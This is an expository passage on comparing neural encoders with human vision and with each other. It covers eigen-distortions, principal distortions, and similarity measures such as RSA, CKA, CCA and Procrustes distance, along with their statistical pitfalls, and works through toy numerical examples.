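Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, used the metric to test whether a model's sensitivities resemble people's. For a given photograph, they calculated the changes that a model predicts will be easiest and hardest to notice. These eigen-distortions are the eigenvectors of M with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, respectively. They look like faint textures, and an experimenter can add them to the photograph at any strength.

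For a colour image 224 pixels on a side, M would have about 23 billion entries. A computer can find the most and least sensitive directions without storing M, because it can multiply M by an image by applying J and then Jᵀ. Berardino and colleagues started from an image of random noise, multiplied it by M, rescaled the result and repeated these steps. Each multiplication stretches the most sensitive direction more than any other, so the result gradually turns toward that direction. In the two-pixel example, starting from (1, 0) gives (5, 1), then (26, 6), then (136, 32), which is within a tenth of a degree of the most sensitive direction. Subtracting the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of M and repeating the procedure finds the least sensitive direction. The public software package plenoptic includes this method.

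The human test used six photographs. On each trial, an observer saw the original and an altered version for one second each, in random order with a half-second gap, and said which looked more distorted. After 120 trials at varying strengths, Berardino and colleagues fitted a curve and took the strength that gave 75% correct as the threshold. For each model, they divided the human threshold for the change it predicted would be hardest to see by the threshold for the change it predicted would be easiest, and used the logarithm of this ratio as the model's score. If human vision has a metric of its own, no pair of directions can give a larger ratio than that metric's own extremes, so a high score means that the model's extremes lie close to the human ones. The score depends only on the directions, so a model that picked the right two but exaggerated the difference between them would score just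 as well.

Ten observers viewed eigen-distortions from six layers of VGG16, a convolutional network trained to classify objects. The early layers predicted human sensitivity better than the later ones. With depth, the changes predicted to be obvious became easier for people to see, but in general so did the changes predicted to be nearly invisible. The later layers no longer responded to some differences that people noticed.

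A second experiment, with 19 observers, compared models that Berardino and colleagues had fitted to human ratings of distorted pictures. One was an ordinary four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters. Another combined the layers of VGG16 using 13 fitted weights. A third imitated the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, and had only 12 parameters. On ratings held back from the fitting, the three performed almost equally well, with correlations of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82. When tested with eigen-distortions, however, the 12-parameter model predicted human thresholds far better than the other two, which did somewhat worse than the early layers of the original VGG16.

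The relay model's success may come from adjusting its response to the surrounding brightness or contrast, as cells in the visual system do. Simpler versions with this adjustment also beat every layer of VGG16 and the larger fitted networks. The test used only six photographs, and all these networks are now old. The more lasting result is that models can agree on a standard collection of distortions and still make very different predictions about distortions outside it.

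### Choosing between two models

Eigen-distortions cannot separate two models that share the same most and least sensitive directions but differ in all the directions between. Measuring a human observer's complete metric would show which model comes closer. *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions* (Zhou, Chun and colleagues, 2023; not the team that ran the leg-counting test) estimates what this would take for an image of 100 × 100 pixels, assuming that human sensitivity to it has 30 independent directions. Recovering the metric would require roughly 10,000 × 30 = 300,000 thresholds. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours for one person and one image.

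The number of dimensions makes this impossible. Hong and colleagues obtained a complete map for colours of equal brightness, which vary in only two dimensions, but no comparable map exists for whole photographs. For the colour map, eight people each completed about 6,000 trials, in which they picked the odd one out of three coloured blobs. A statistical model filled in the thresholds between the tested colours by assuming that the noise changes smoothly from one colour to the next. The researchers checked the result against another 6,000 trials from each person.

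Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring only where two models disagree most. If the models have metrics M_A and M_B, the most useful changes are the ones for which the ratio of the two predictions,

(eᵀM_A e) / (eᵀM_B e)

is as large or as small as possible. They are solutions of M_A e = λM_B e, which mathematicians call a generalised eigenvalue problem, and each λ is the value of the ratio for its solution. Zhou and colleagues write the ratio with the inverse matrices when those exist, which leads to the same extreme values but in general to different directions.

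The two versions of the two-pixel example can serve as the models. Model A has equal noise in both units, and model B has the extra noise in its first unit. Solving the equation gives λ = 4 for the change (1, −1), which brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by the same amount. This change cancels out in the second unit, so only the first unit, whose noise differs between the models, can detect it. The change (0, 1) gives λ = 1 because it affects only the second unit, whose noise is the same in both models.

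With both changes scaled to a length of 1, model A predicts a d′ of 1.41 for (1, −1) and 1.00 for (0, 1). Model B predicts 0.71 and 1.00. A human observer can therefore choose between the models by looking at the original and the two altered versions and saying which change is easier to see.

A single comparison can distinguish the models because they disagree about which change is easier to see. If both had predicted that (1, −1) was easier to see, one by a factor of ten and the other by a factor of seven, the observer's answer would not distinguish them. The experimenter would have to measure both thresholds or adjust the strengths of the changes until the models predicted different answers. One answer from one person can also be a guess, so in practice the experimenter needs to repeat the comparison over many images.

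Zhou and colleagues first applied the method to colour. Both of their models assume that the eye's three types of cone cell respond in proportion to the light they receive. The models differ only in their noise, which is the same at every level of response in one and grows in variance with the response in the other, as the random arrival of light would suggest. MacAdam's original measurements took 25,000 trials per observer, but choosing between the two models for a new observer would take 25, one for each of his reference colours, or about three minutes.

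Compared with MacAdam's data, the model with growing noise tended to tilt the ellipses wrongly in the green–yellow region, and the model with constant noise did so in the purple–red region. Zhou and colleagues combined the two, giving each cone type noise with a standard deviation of σ + c√μ, where μ is its average response. The combined model matched the measured ellipses more closely than either model alone. This is not surprising, since it includes both as special cases, but the comparison did show where each simple assumption fails.

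The other application compared two small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer, both trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. One had an L1 penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes many of them to zero. The other had an L2 penalty on the squares of its weights, which mainly discourages large ones. They reproduced the digits about equally well, with average errors of 0.017 and 0.012.

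Each autoencoder did not respond to some directions of change, so Zhou and colleagues modified the search. For each digit, they looked for the change that should produce no response in one network and the strongest response in the other, then swapped the networks' roles. Two participants judged such pairs for 200 digits, and their answers favoured the L1 network on 78% and 80% of the digits, far above chance. Results from two people and two tiny networks cannot establish that L1 penalties generally make a network more like human vision. But the method did find a consistent difference between these two networks that their reconstruction errors would not have suggested.

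### Separating a whole set of models

The number of changes to test grows quickly with the number of models. For four models, eigen-distortions require eight changes per image, and comparing every pair with the method of Zhou and colleagues requires twelve. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that requires only two, however many models are compared.

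For any two changes u and v, each model predicts a ratio, d′(u)/d′(v), that measures how much easier u is to see than v. The logarithm of this ratio gives each model a position on a line. Feather and colleagues search for the u and v that spread the models out most, as measured by the variance of their positions. They call this pair the principal distortions, by analogy with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. The overall amount of noise has no effect because it cancels in the ratio.

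For the two-pixel models, the best pair is again (1, −1) and (0, 1). Model A predicts a ratio of 1.41 and model B predicts 0.71. A third model, C, with a noise variance of 1 in the first unit and 4 in the second, predicts 2.83, and the same pair is still the best for separating all three. A person whose ratio was 1.3 would be closest to model A. With a larger set of models, an experimenter could discard those furthest from the human ratio, calculate a new pair for the rest and repeat the process.

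Feather and colleagues applied the method to several layers of AlexNet and ResNet50, two convolutional networks trained to classify photographs, using 100 images. The principal distortions consistently showed that AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in the textured, high-contrast parts of an image, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth areas such as plain sky. The result held for three copies of each network trained from different random starting points.

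Feather and colleagues blurred either the object or the background in 72 photographs, and the change that AlexNet was most sensitive to moved to whichever part was still sharp. They ran this test because photographers often blur the background, so AlexNet might have been responding to the main object. Adding one of the distortions to an image could also change one network's label but not the other's, so these differences in sensitivity affect what the networks output.

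They then added versions of the networks with different training. Some had been trained on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted with misleading textures to make networks rely more on shape. The principal distortions still divided these networks by architecture, with both AlexNets on one side and both ResNets on the other. Others had undergone adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered slightly to make it fail. Here the distortions divided the networks by training instead. The standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones were more sensitive to smooth shifts of colour and to shading around edges.

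These divisions show only which difference was largest. Training on repainted photographs may also have changed the networks' sensitivities, but by less than the gap between AlexNet and ResNet50. The method also picks up quirks of a network's architecture. When Feather and colleagues compared a vision transformer with EfficientNet, a more recent convolutional network, the change the transformer detected best contained a visible grid matching its image patches.

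None of this work properly tested human observers. Feather and colleagues generated distortions for four versions of the relay model from the eigen-distortion study, but judged them by eye. The most complete version and the simplest both seemed close to human vision. The simplest had been the weakest of the four in the earlier experiment, so agreement on a single ratio is not strong evidence. *Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry* (Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues, 2025) lists human experiments as future work.

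Reducing each metric to one ratio also discards most of its information. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) instead compares whole metrics, using a distance that has an upper limit and ignores overall scale. This method suits comparisons between networks, but it does not produce a pair of images to show someone in an experiment.

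### Where the metric fails

The metric describes the effect of very small changes, but M doesn't indicate how small they must be. For example, a unit might stay at zero until a pixel's brightness reaches 1, then increase by the same amount as the brightness. At a brightness of 0.9 the slope is zero, so the predicted threshold is infinite. Yet brightening the pixel by 0.2 raises the activation to 0.1, and if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, d′ is 2. Predictions for the least noticeable changes are especially prone to this error, because those changes must be large before anyone can see them.

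The calculation also needs a slope to exist. At a brightness of exactly 1, the unit in this example has a slope of 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so it has no Jacobian there. *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022) notes that such points occupy no volume in the space of inputs, so a randomly chosen image will almost never fall on one. Rounding is a bigger problem because a network that rounds its activations coarsely has a slope of zero nearly everywhere. Researchers have to calculate its Jacobian as if the rounding were absent. If a commercial model returns only words, they have no activations from which to calculate a Jacobian.

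Many encoders must have directions in which the metric is exactly zero. If a state has 512 numbers and the image has 150,528, at least 150,016 independent directions of change leave the state unaltered to a first approximation. M then has no inverse, and there is no single least noticeable change, because any mixture of these directions qualifies. The deepest layer of VGG16 in the eigen-distortion study had fewer outputs than the image had pixels, so the least noticeable change computed for it was partly arbitrary. Feather and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the diagonal of M when this causes trouble, which assumes that the encoder is slightly sensitive to every change.

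Even where sensitivity is not zero, it varies greatly with the direction of the change. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) measured how far an encoder's output moves for a given amount of change to the image. Changes in directions chosen for the greatest effect moved the output about 100 times as far as changes in random directions, and about 10,000 times as far as changes in directions where the Jacobian is close to zero.

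*JLD* (2026) uses this unevenness to measure how different two pictures look. It calculates how strongly an encoder's output responds to changes in its intermediate patch vectors, averages the result over 100 unlabelled photographs and keeps the 64 directions that affect the output most. It then compares the pictures by their distance along these directions. Fitting the measure takes 35 seconds and requires no human ratings, although human data helped to select the settings from 245 candidates.

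A larger change in a direction where the metric is zero can still affect the network's response. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) shows that the inputs a network treats as equivalent generally lie along curves, so a straight line in such a direction soon leaves the curve. Staying on the curve requires recalculating the metric after every step, and *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024) applies this procedure to transformers.

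Each metric describes sensitivity around only one image. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) calculated a summary of the Jacobian for 26 vision models, once with natural photographs and once with images of pure noise. The two sets of values correlated at only 0.60. Both predicted how well the models did on a test of binding, the ability to keep track of which features belong together, but the values from photographs predicted it better (0.69 against 0.62). *MAME* (2025) takes its directions from a large set of photographs rather than a single image, and tests them on people. It suggests that this may work less well for the early stages of vision, where sensitivity may depend more on the particular image.

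## Mapping states by how similar they are

The local metric describes small changes to a single image, so it doesn't show whether an encoder places a red circle closer to a green circle or to a red triangle. To find out, researchers measure the distance between the encoder's states for every pair of images in a set and enter the results in a table called a dissimilarity matrix. They can then draw the table as a map or compare it with the table from another system.

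### Filling in the table

The experimenter has to choose the images, the layer and the distance measure. A set of n images has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 images give 4,950 distances and 1,000 images give 499,500.

In a layer with only two units, one unit might represent colour, with an activation of 1 for red and 0 for green, and the other shape, with 1 for a triangle and 0 for a circle. A green circle then has the state (0, 0), a red circle (1, 0), a red triangle (1, 1) and a green triangle (0, 1). These states are the corners of a unit square, so the states of two images lie 1 apart if the images differ in one property and √2 ≈ 1.41 apart if they differ in both.

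Each choice limits what the table can show. If every image in the set were red, the table would contain nothing about colour. A different layer might separate the shapes but not the colours. Straight-line distance works for all four states, but cosine similarity is undefined for the green circle, because its state, (0, 0), has no direction.

### Drawing the table as a map

Multidimensional scaling, the approach behind Shepard's colour circle, can draw the table on a page. One version minimises the total squared error,

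Σ (dᵢⱼ − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖)²

where dᵢⱼ is the distance in the table and pᵢ is the position of image i on the page. Shepard's version tries to preserve only the order of the distances, from smallest to largest.

The classical version needs no trial and error. It squares every distance in the table and then subtracts the averages of the rows and columns:

B = −½ C D₂ C

D₂ holds the squared distances and C is the matrix that subtracts the averages. The eigenvectors of B, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the coordinates of the points. For the four shapes, B has two eigenvalues of 1 and two of 0, so two dimensions are enough. The map shows the original square, possibly rotated or mirrored.

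Most encoder states don't fit on a page so neatly. Four states that are all the same distance apart form a tetrahedron, and any flat drawing of it makes some distances too long or too short. With hundreds of dimensions the distortion can be much worse, so an apparent cluster in a drawing needs checking against the table. For the same reason, researchers compare two systems using the tables or the states themselves.

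### Four ways to compare two systems

Suppose a second encoder has the same two units, but its colour unit has an activation of 3 for red instead of 1. The square becomes a 3-by-1 rectangle. Images that differ only in colour are now 3 apart, images that differ only in shape are still 1 apart, and images that differ in both are √10 ≈ 3.16 apart.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced to neuroscience in 2008, compares the two tables of distances. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) describes it as two steps: one measure compares the states within each system, and another compares the resulting tables. If v(X) lists the distances in one system and v(Y) lists them in the other, a common form is

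RSA = corr[v(X), v(Y)]

The list of distances is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1.41, 1.41) for the square and (3, 1, 3, 1, 3.16, 3.16) for the rectangle. Their Pearson correlation is 0.56, or 0.59 if the distances are squared first. Their rank correlation is 0.87. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) reports that the original proposal used ranks.

The other three measures start from the states. Let X be a matrix with one row for each image and one column for each unit, with the average of each column subtracted, and let Y be the same for the other system. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

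CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For the square and the rectangle, this is 10/(√2 × √82) = 0.78. The formula is equivalent to comparing the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain the products of every pair of states. With straight-line distances, XXᵀ is also the matrix B from classical scaling. CKA and RSA are therefore close relatives, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) treats CKA as equivalent to a centred form of RSA.

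Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in each system such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the images. It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With N units in each system, a common score is the average squared correlation,

CCA = (1/N) Σ ρᵢ²

The colour units in the two encoders correlate perfectly, as do the shape units, so the score is 1.

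Procrustes distance measures how far apart the states remain after the best possible rotation or reflection R:

P = min ‖X − YR‖

No rotation improves the match here. Once both sets are centred, each corner of the square lies 1 unit from the matching corner of the rectangle, so the distance is √4 = 2. Scaling both sets to an overall size of 1 first reduces the distance to 0.46, where 0 is a perfect match and 1.41 is the maximum.

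| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores overall scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | Square and rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Pearson correlation of distances) | Yes | Yes | No | 0.56 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.78 |
| CCA (average squared correlation) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | No | No | 2.00 |
| Procrustes distance after scaling | Yes | Yes | No | 0.46 |

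An invertible linear map is any combination of rotating, stretching and shearing that a later layer could undo. Dividing the colour unit's activation by 3 undoes the stretch, so the rectangle contains the same information as the square, and in that sense the perfect score from CCA is correct. In the rectangle, however, it takes much less noise to hide a difference in shape than one in colour, and the other measures reflect that change. The score therefore depends on which differences the researcher chooses to ignore.

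Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that a similarity measure that is unchanged by any invertible linear map cannot meaningfully compare states with more dimensions than there are images. With that many dimensions, some linear map will almost always turn one set of states exactly into the other. Two layers of three units each will usually get a perfect CCA score on any four images, whatever the layers compute.

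Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tested the measures on small networks trained from different random starting points. They used each measure to match the layers of one network to the same layers of another, using 1,024 images. Linear CKA matched 94.4% of the layers correctly, Procrustes distance 66.0% and CCA 12.5%. This is a useful check, but only of whether a measure can be used to identify the same layer in similar networks.

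### Similarity as agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that several of these scores measure how well linear readouts from the two systems agree. A readout's target is a list z with one number for each image, such as 1 for red and −1 for green. Harvey and colleagues choose the readout's weights w to maximise

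(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term rewards outputs that follow the target, and the second applies a penalty specified by the matrix G. The best weights are w = (1/n) G⁻¹Xᵀz.

One can compare two systems by training a readout on each for the same target, multiplying the two outputs for each image and adding up the products. This total is then averaged over random targets and divided by the same quantity for each system compared with itself. The result is linear CKA if training penalizes large weights, and the CCA score if it penalizes large outputs.

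The four shapes show why the two scores differ. With a penalty on large weights, the square gives equally strong readouts for colour and shape. In the rectangle, the colour unit's activations and best weight are both three times as large as the shape unit's, so the colour readout is nine times as strong. A linear readout cannot pick out the red triangle and the green circle together from either system, so that target does not affect the score. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the strengths (1, 1) and (9, 1), which is 0.78. With a penalty on large outputs, colour and shape have equal strength in both systems, and the score is 1.

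A researcher can also mix the two penalties, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* proposed. An equal mixture gives 0.88 for the square and the rectangle.

Procrustes distance is a stricter measure than these averages. Harvey and colleagues prove that when it is small, and the states have been suitably normalised, the average difference between the readouts must also be small. A small average difference guarantees a small Procrustes distance only if the systems differ in a few dimensions. For example, if the average squared difference between readouts is 0.02, Procrustes distance is at most 0.45 when the difference occupies about two dimensions, but can reach 1.0 when it is spread over about fifty.

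This interpretation makes the scores easier to understand, but the average weights every possible target equally. Most random targets divide the images in ways that no later layer would need, so two encoders could agree on nearly all of them and still differ on the one that matters, such as whether a traffic light is red. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst cases, and a researcher with a particular task in mind can use it as the target. Agreement between readouts doesn't show whether the same small changes to an image affect both systems, so Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani compare local metrics instead.

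### Dividing by the noise

Straight-line distance gives a difference of 1 the same weight in every unit, however noisy the unit is. When some units are noisier than others, *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) recommends the Mahalanobis distance, which has the same formula as d′, so the dissimilarity matrix becomes a table of d′ values. Suppose the noise in the rectangle's colour unit has a standard deviation of 3, and the noise in every other unit in the two encoders has a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each unit's response by its noise turns the rectangle back into the square, and all the measures give a perfect match. The experimenter chooses the noise for an encoder, and that choice partly determines the similarity score.

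The same distance therefore measures both similarity and discriminability, at least when the noise is normally distributed and the same for every image. The table can also rank the similarity of pairs that a discrimination test can't rank because the colors in each are too easy to tell apart, such as orange with red and orange with blue.

### Different units, same distances

A unit's tuning is how it responds to different inputs. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the tuning of all the units determines the distances between states, but that different tunings can produce the same distances. If we rotate the square by 45 degrees, one of the new units has an activation of 1.41 for the red triangle, 0.71 for the red circle and the green triangle, and 0 for the green circle. The other has an activation of −0.71 for the red circle, 0.71 for the green triangle and 0 for the remaining two. Neither new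 unit represents colour or shape alone, but all six distances are unchanged.

Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate this with a simulated population of nerve cells that respond to the orientation of an edge. In one version, every cell has a smooth, bell-shaped response centred on its preferred orientation. In another, they shift and rotate the set of responses, so the individual curves look quite different, but the dissimilarity matrix and the map drawn from it stay the same. If the noise is equal and independent in every cell, readouts that can combine the cells freely also perform equally well on both versions.

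A table of distances can't show whether a few specialised units carry a distinction or many units share it. It also can't show that two systems with matching tables have similar parts. Both limits matter to anyone who wants to know how a network computes its states.

### Shifted groups and outliers

Stretching the square into the rectangle has the same effect as moving the two red states 2 units further from the green ones. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens to linear CKA when part of a set moves in this way. If a fraction ρ of the states stays in place and the rest move together in one direction, the CKA between the old and new sets approaches

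ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √R

as the shift grows. Here m is the average of the states that stay in place, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the original states, and R is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the states effectively occupy. For the square, the limit is 1 × 0.25/0.5 × √2 = 0.71.

A single outlier can have a far greater effect. Moving one state away from 9,999 others is equivalent to moving the others away from it, so ρ is 1/10,000. If that state had a typical length and R was 100, CKA would fall towards 0.001, even though the other 9,999 states had kept all their distances from each other.

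Davari and colleagues confirmed this with 20,000 artificial states, half in one 1,000-dimensional cube and half in another. When they moved one cube away from the other, CKA quickly dropped below 0.2, although nothing had changed within either cube. They also tested the states of 10,000 images from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Moving a whole class in a direction that kept the classes separate brought CKA close to zero, but the same linear classifier was still more than 90% correct on both the original and the altered states. Moving the state of a single image had a similar effect, but it had to be moved much farther.

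They could also change CKA scores on purpose. They retrained a network with 85.9% accuracy so that all its layers scored as similar, and accuracy fell only to 85.5%. Retraining it so that the layers scored as different gave 85.4%. They also produced tables of layer scores that resembled a Christmas tree and a sword. In the network with artificially similar layers, a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest.

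CKA is calculated correctly in these cases, because the distances between the groups did change. The mistake is to treat a high or low score as proof of whether two networks work alike. Ordinary training may rarely produce such extreme shifts, but Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dominant images caused high CKA between the later layers of large networks. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) found a related problem when CKA was the training goal. Training on recordings from different subjects' brains raised CKA within the training batches, but the RSA score on new data fell from 0.153 to 0.135 as the CKA goal received more weight.

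Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and plotting the states. Another simple check is to recalculate the score without the most distant states. Davari and colleagues also tried RBF CKA, a non-linear version in which pairs of states count for less the further apart they are. With a narrow enough setting, moving the cube did not change the score at all, but the measure then captured only very local relationships, and they considered it less informative.

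### Dominance by a few strong features

CKA gives large differences much more weight than small ones. For example, a layer might have one dimension with variance 100 and twenty with variance 1, all uncorrelated. Deleting the twenty weaker dimensions would leave a CKA of 0.999 between the old and new layers, even if those dimensions held all the encoder's information about shape. Davari and colleagues describe earlier work in which removing the weaker components in real networks hardly affected CKA but made readouts significantly less accurate.

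Duplicating a unit changes the distances between states in the same way as strengthening its response. A layer with nine identical colour units and one shape unit gives exactly the same distances as the rectangle. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that scaling or duplicating features can change linear CKA even between networks that share the same essential features, and defines a version of CKA that removes this effect.

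A more common correction is to rescale the states so that every direction has equal variance, which turns CKA into CCA. Weak directions then count as much as strong ones, even when they contain mostly noise. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* warns that CCA becomes sensitive to small disturbances when the variances are very unequal. The mixed penalty described earlier is a compromise, but researchers have to choose how to weight the mixture.

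The choice between RSA and CKA does not always matter much. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used both to compare people's brain responses to scenes, and the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.91 across brain regions. CKA did give relatively higher scores to one later visual region and lower scores to the early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components.

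### Wide layers and small samples

Two sets of states can look similar by chance. If two layers have d independent, normally distributed units each and are completely unrelated, their linear CKA on n images is about d/(n + d) on average. With 1,000 units per layer, that is 0.5 for 1,000 images, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.01 for 100,000. The units in trained networks are correlated, which lowers their effective number and reduces this chance similarity, but a wide layer may still look more similar to other layers than a narrow one does.

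Part of the inflation in CKA scores comes from comparing each image with itself. A state's dot product with itself is large in any system, so the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ resemble each other even when the other entries don't. Corrected versions of CKA, such as the one in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), remove most of this effect.

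They can't remove all of it. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no method can estimate CKA or squared Procrustes distance from samples without some bias. They propose a related quantity, the centred kernel distance, which leaves out CKA's division and instead averages the squared differences between the two centred tables of products. It does have an unbiased estimate. The variance of that estimate is at most proportional to D²ε + ε², where D is the true distance and

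ε = 1/n + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂

for n images and N₁ and N₂ sampled units. With 1,000 images and 500 units from each system, ε is 0.005, and doubling the number of images only reduces it to 0.0045. The rate does not depend on how many ways the images can vary, so photographs need not require vastly more data than simple patterns.

The centred kernel distance also satisfies the triangle inequality: the distance from one network to another is never longer than a route through a third. CKA doesn't satisfy it, which makes it less suitable for maps of many networks. Researchers have drawn such maps anyway. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), for example, used multidimensional scaling to plot networks as points and found that they clustered by architecture. However, the centred kernel distance depends on the overall scale of the activations,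 so multiplying one encoder's states by ten changes the result.

The number of images needed also depends on the measure. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images. RBF CKA with a narrow kernel still varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images, because it depends more on which images are in the set.

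Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any of these measures. They shuffle the images in one system, so that the state for a dog might be paired with the other system's state for a car, and recalculate the score. Repeating this 200 times, for example, shows what scores arise by chance. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is

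(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.60 with a τ of 0.52 therefore becomes 0.17. The method assumes that the images are interchangeable when there is no real relationship. If they come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffling has to respect the groups.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates similarity scores further. Comparing a 12-layer encoder with a 24-layer one gives 288 pairs, and the highest of 288 chance scores will usually be well above average. Correcting each pair separately doesn't account for this, so Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer, record the highest score each time and use those values to set τ.

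They used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that vision and language models converge on the same representation of the world as they improve. They compared 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, all from older model families, on 1,024 images with matching texts. Before correction, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's performance. After correction, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores showed no systematic increase with model size.

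A measure based on neighbours held up much better. It is the share of each image's ten nearest neighbours that two systems have in common. With 1,024 images, chance alone gives a share of about 1%, however wide the layers are. The measure's correlation with performance stayed near 0.85 after correction. As models improved, they had more neighbours in common, but Gröger and colleagues found no such convergence in the distances between images.

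## Building a map of the whole from small differences

A local metric gives the thresholds around one image, and a dissimilarity matrix gives the distances between images that may look nothing alike. If small differences add up, an experimenter could work out the distances from the thresholds alone by counting the just noticeable steps from one input to another, as Fechner did for his scale of sensation. The inputs could be colours, photographs or anything else that can change gradually.

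Rosenthal makes the stronger claim that "there is no measure of similarity or difference other than number of JNDs". He accepts that JNDs vary in physical size. One advantage he sees in counting them is that each mental quality then depends only on its barely distinguishable neighbours. If similarity were more basic than JNDs, each quality would depend on its relation to every other quality in the space, which he considers an unfounded holism.

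Most comparisons of encoders use the straight-line distance between two states and ignore whatever lies between them. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance usually work this way. Counting the small steps from one state to the other can give a different answer, even for a very simple encoder.

### A walk along a half circle

Suppose an experimenter gradually changes one image into another, and the encoder's states trace half a circle of radius 1. The noise is equal in every unit, and two states are just noticeably different when they are 0.1 apart. The path is π ≈ 3.14 long, so it contains 31 steps of that size. The straight line between its ends is only 2 long and contains 20.

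In general, let x(t) be the input at point t on the route, ẋ(t) the rate at which it changes, and M the local metric there. The total discriminability along the route is

L = ∫ √(ẋᵀMẋ) dt

This adds up the d′ of one tiny change after another. With independent noise of σ in each unit, L is the length of the path that the states trace, divided by σ. The d′ between the two end states is the straight-line distance divided by σ. Near the start of the walk these hardly differ, but the gap widens as the path bends:

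| Steps from the start | Distance along the path | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| 31 | 3.10 | 2.00 |

Suppose another encoder lays the same inputs along a straight line of length 3.14. Its thresholds are the same everywhere and the walk still takes 31 steps, but the ends are 3.14 apart instead of 2. No test of neighbouring inputs can distinguish the two encoders. Testing inputs further apart doesn't help much. At five steps apart, the straight-line distances in the two encoders differ by only 1%, and an observer would already be correct more than 99.9% of the time. When the inputs are far enough apart for the curve to change the distance substantially, the observer would get every answer right with either encoder.

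The curve can still affect later layers. On the half circle, a linear readout can pick out the middle third of the inputs, because their states lie furthest from the line joining the two ends. A linear readout can't do this on the straight line, because any cut-off that includes the middle third also includes one of the ends.

Similarity scores reflect the bend, but sometimes only weakly. For evenly spaced inputs, linear CKA between the half circle and the straight line is 0.97. If the route forms a full circle in one encoder and stays straight in the other, CKA drops to 0.43, even though the thresholds still match everywhere.

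### Which steps to count

The number of steps between two states also depends on which inputs are available. If the states of pure hues form a circle of radius 1, opposite hues are about 31 steps apart in either direction. If duller colours are included and their states fill the inside of the circle, a path through grey takes only 20 steps. For an encoder, the experimenter could allow any arrangement of pixels, but the shortest path between two photographs might then pass through images that look like noise. Allowing only realistic photographs avoids this, but there may be none between a teapot and a zebra.

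The integral and the literal walk can also give different counts. Suppose the states zigzag as the image changes, repeatedly moving forward by 0.02 and back by 0.01. The path is then three times as long as the net distance covered, so a net distance of 3 gives a path of 9 and a count of 90 JNDs. Someone who looked for the next noticeable input would step over the zigzags, which are smaller than the threshold, and count about 30. Networks may well contain such small irregularities, so a count from local metrics needs checking against actual threshold-sized steps.

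Large steps have a different drawback, because they cut across curves and make the total too short. If the threshold were 1 instead of 0.1, the walk round the half circle would take exactly 3 steps, for a total of 3 instead of 3.14.

Rosenthal also notes that one stimulus can be indistinguishable from the members of two different sets, even though people can tell the sets apart. He therefore represents each quality as a tiny region instead of a point. This makes a count of steps slightly uncertain, but it would not turn 20 into 31.

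### When similarity and thresholds disagree

The two encoders in the example have the same noise. In the paper that introduced their method for choosing between models, Zhou and colleagues give three toy representations in which the noise can also differ. Each has two noisy units that respond to a stimulus that varies in only one dimension, such as brightness.

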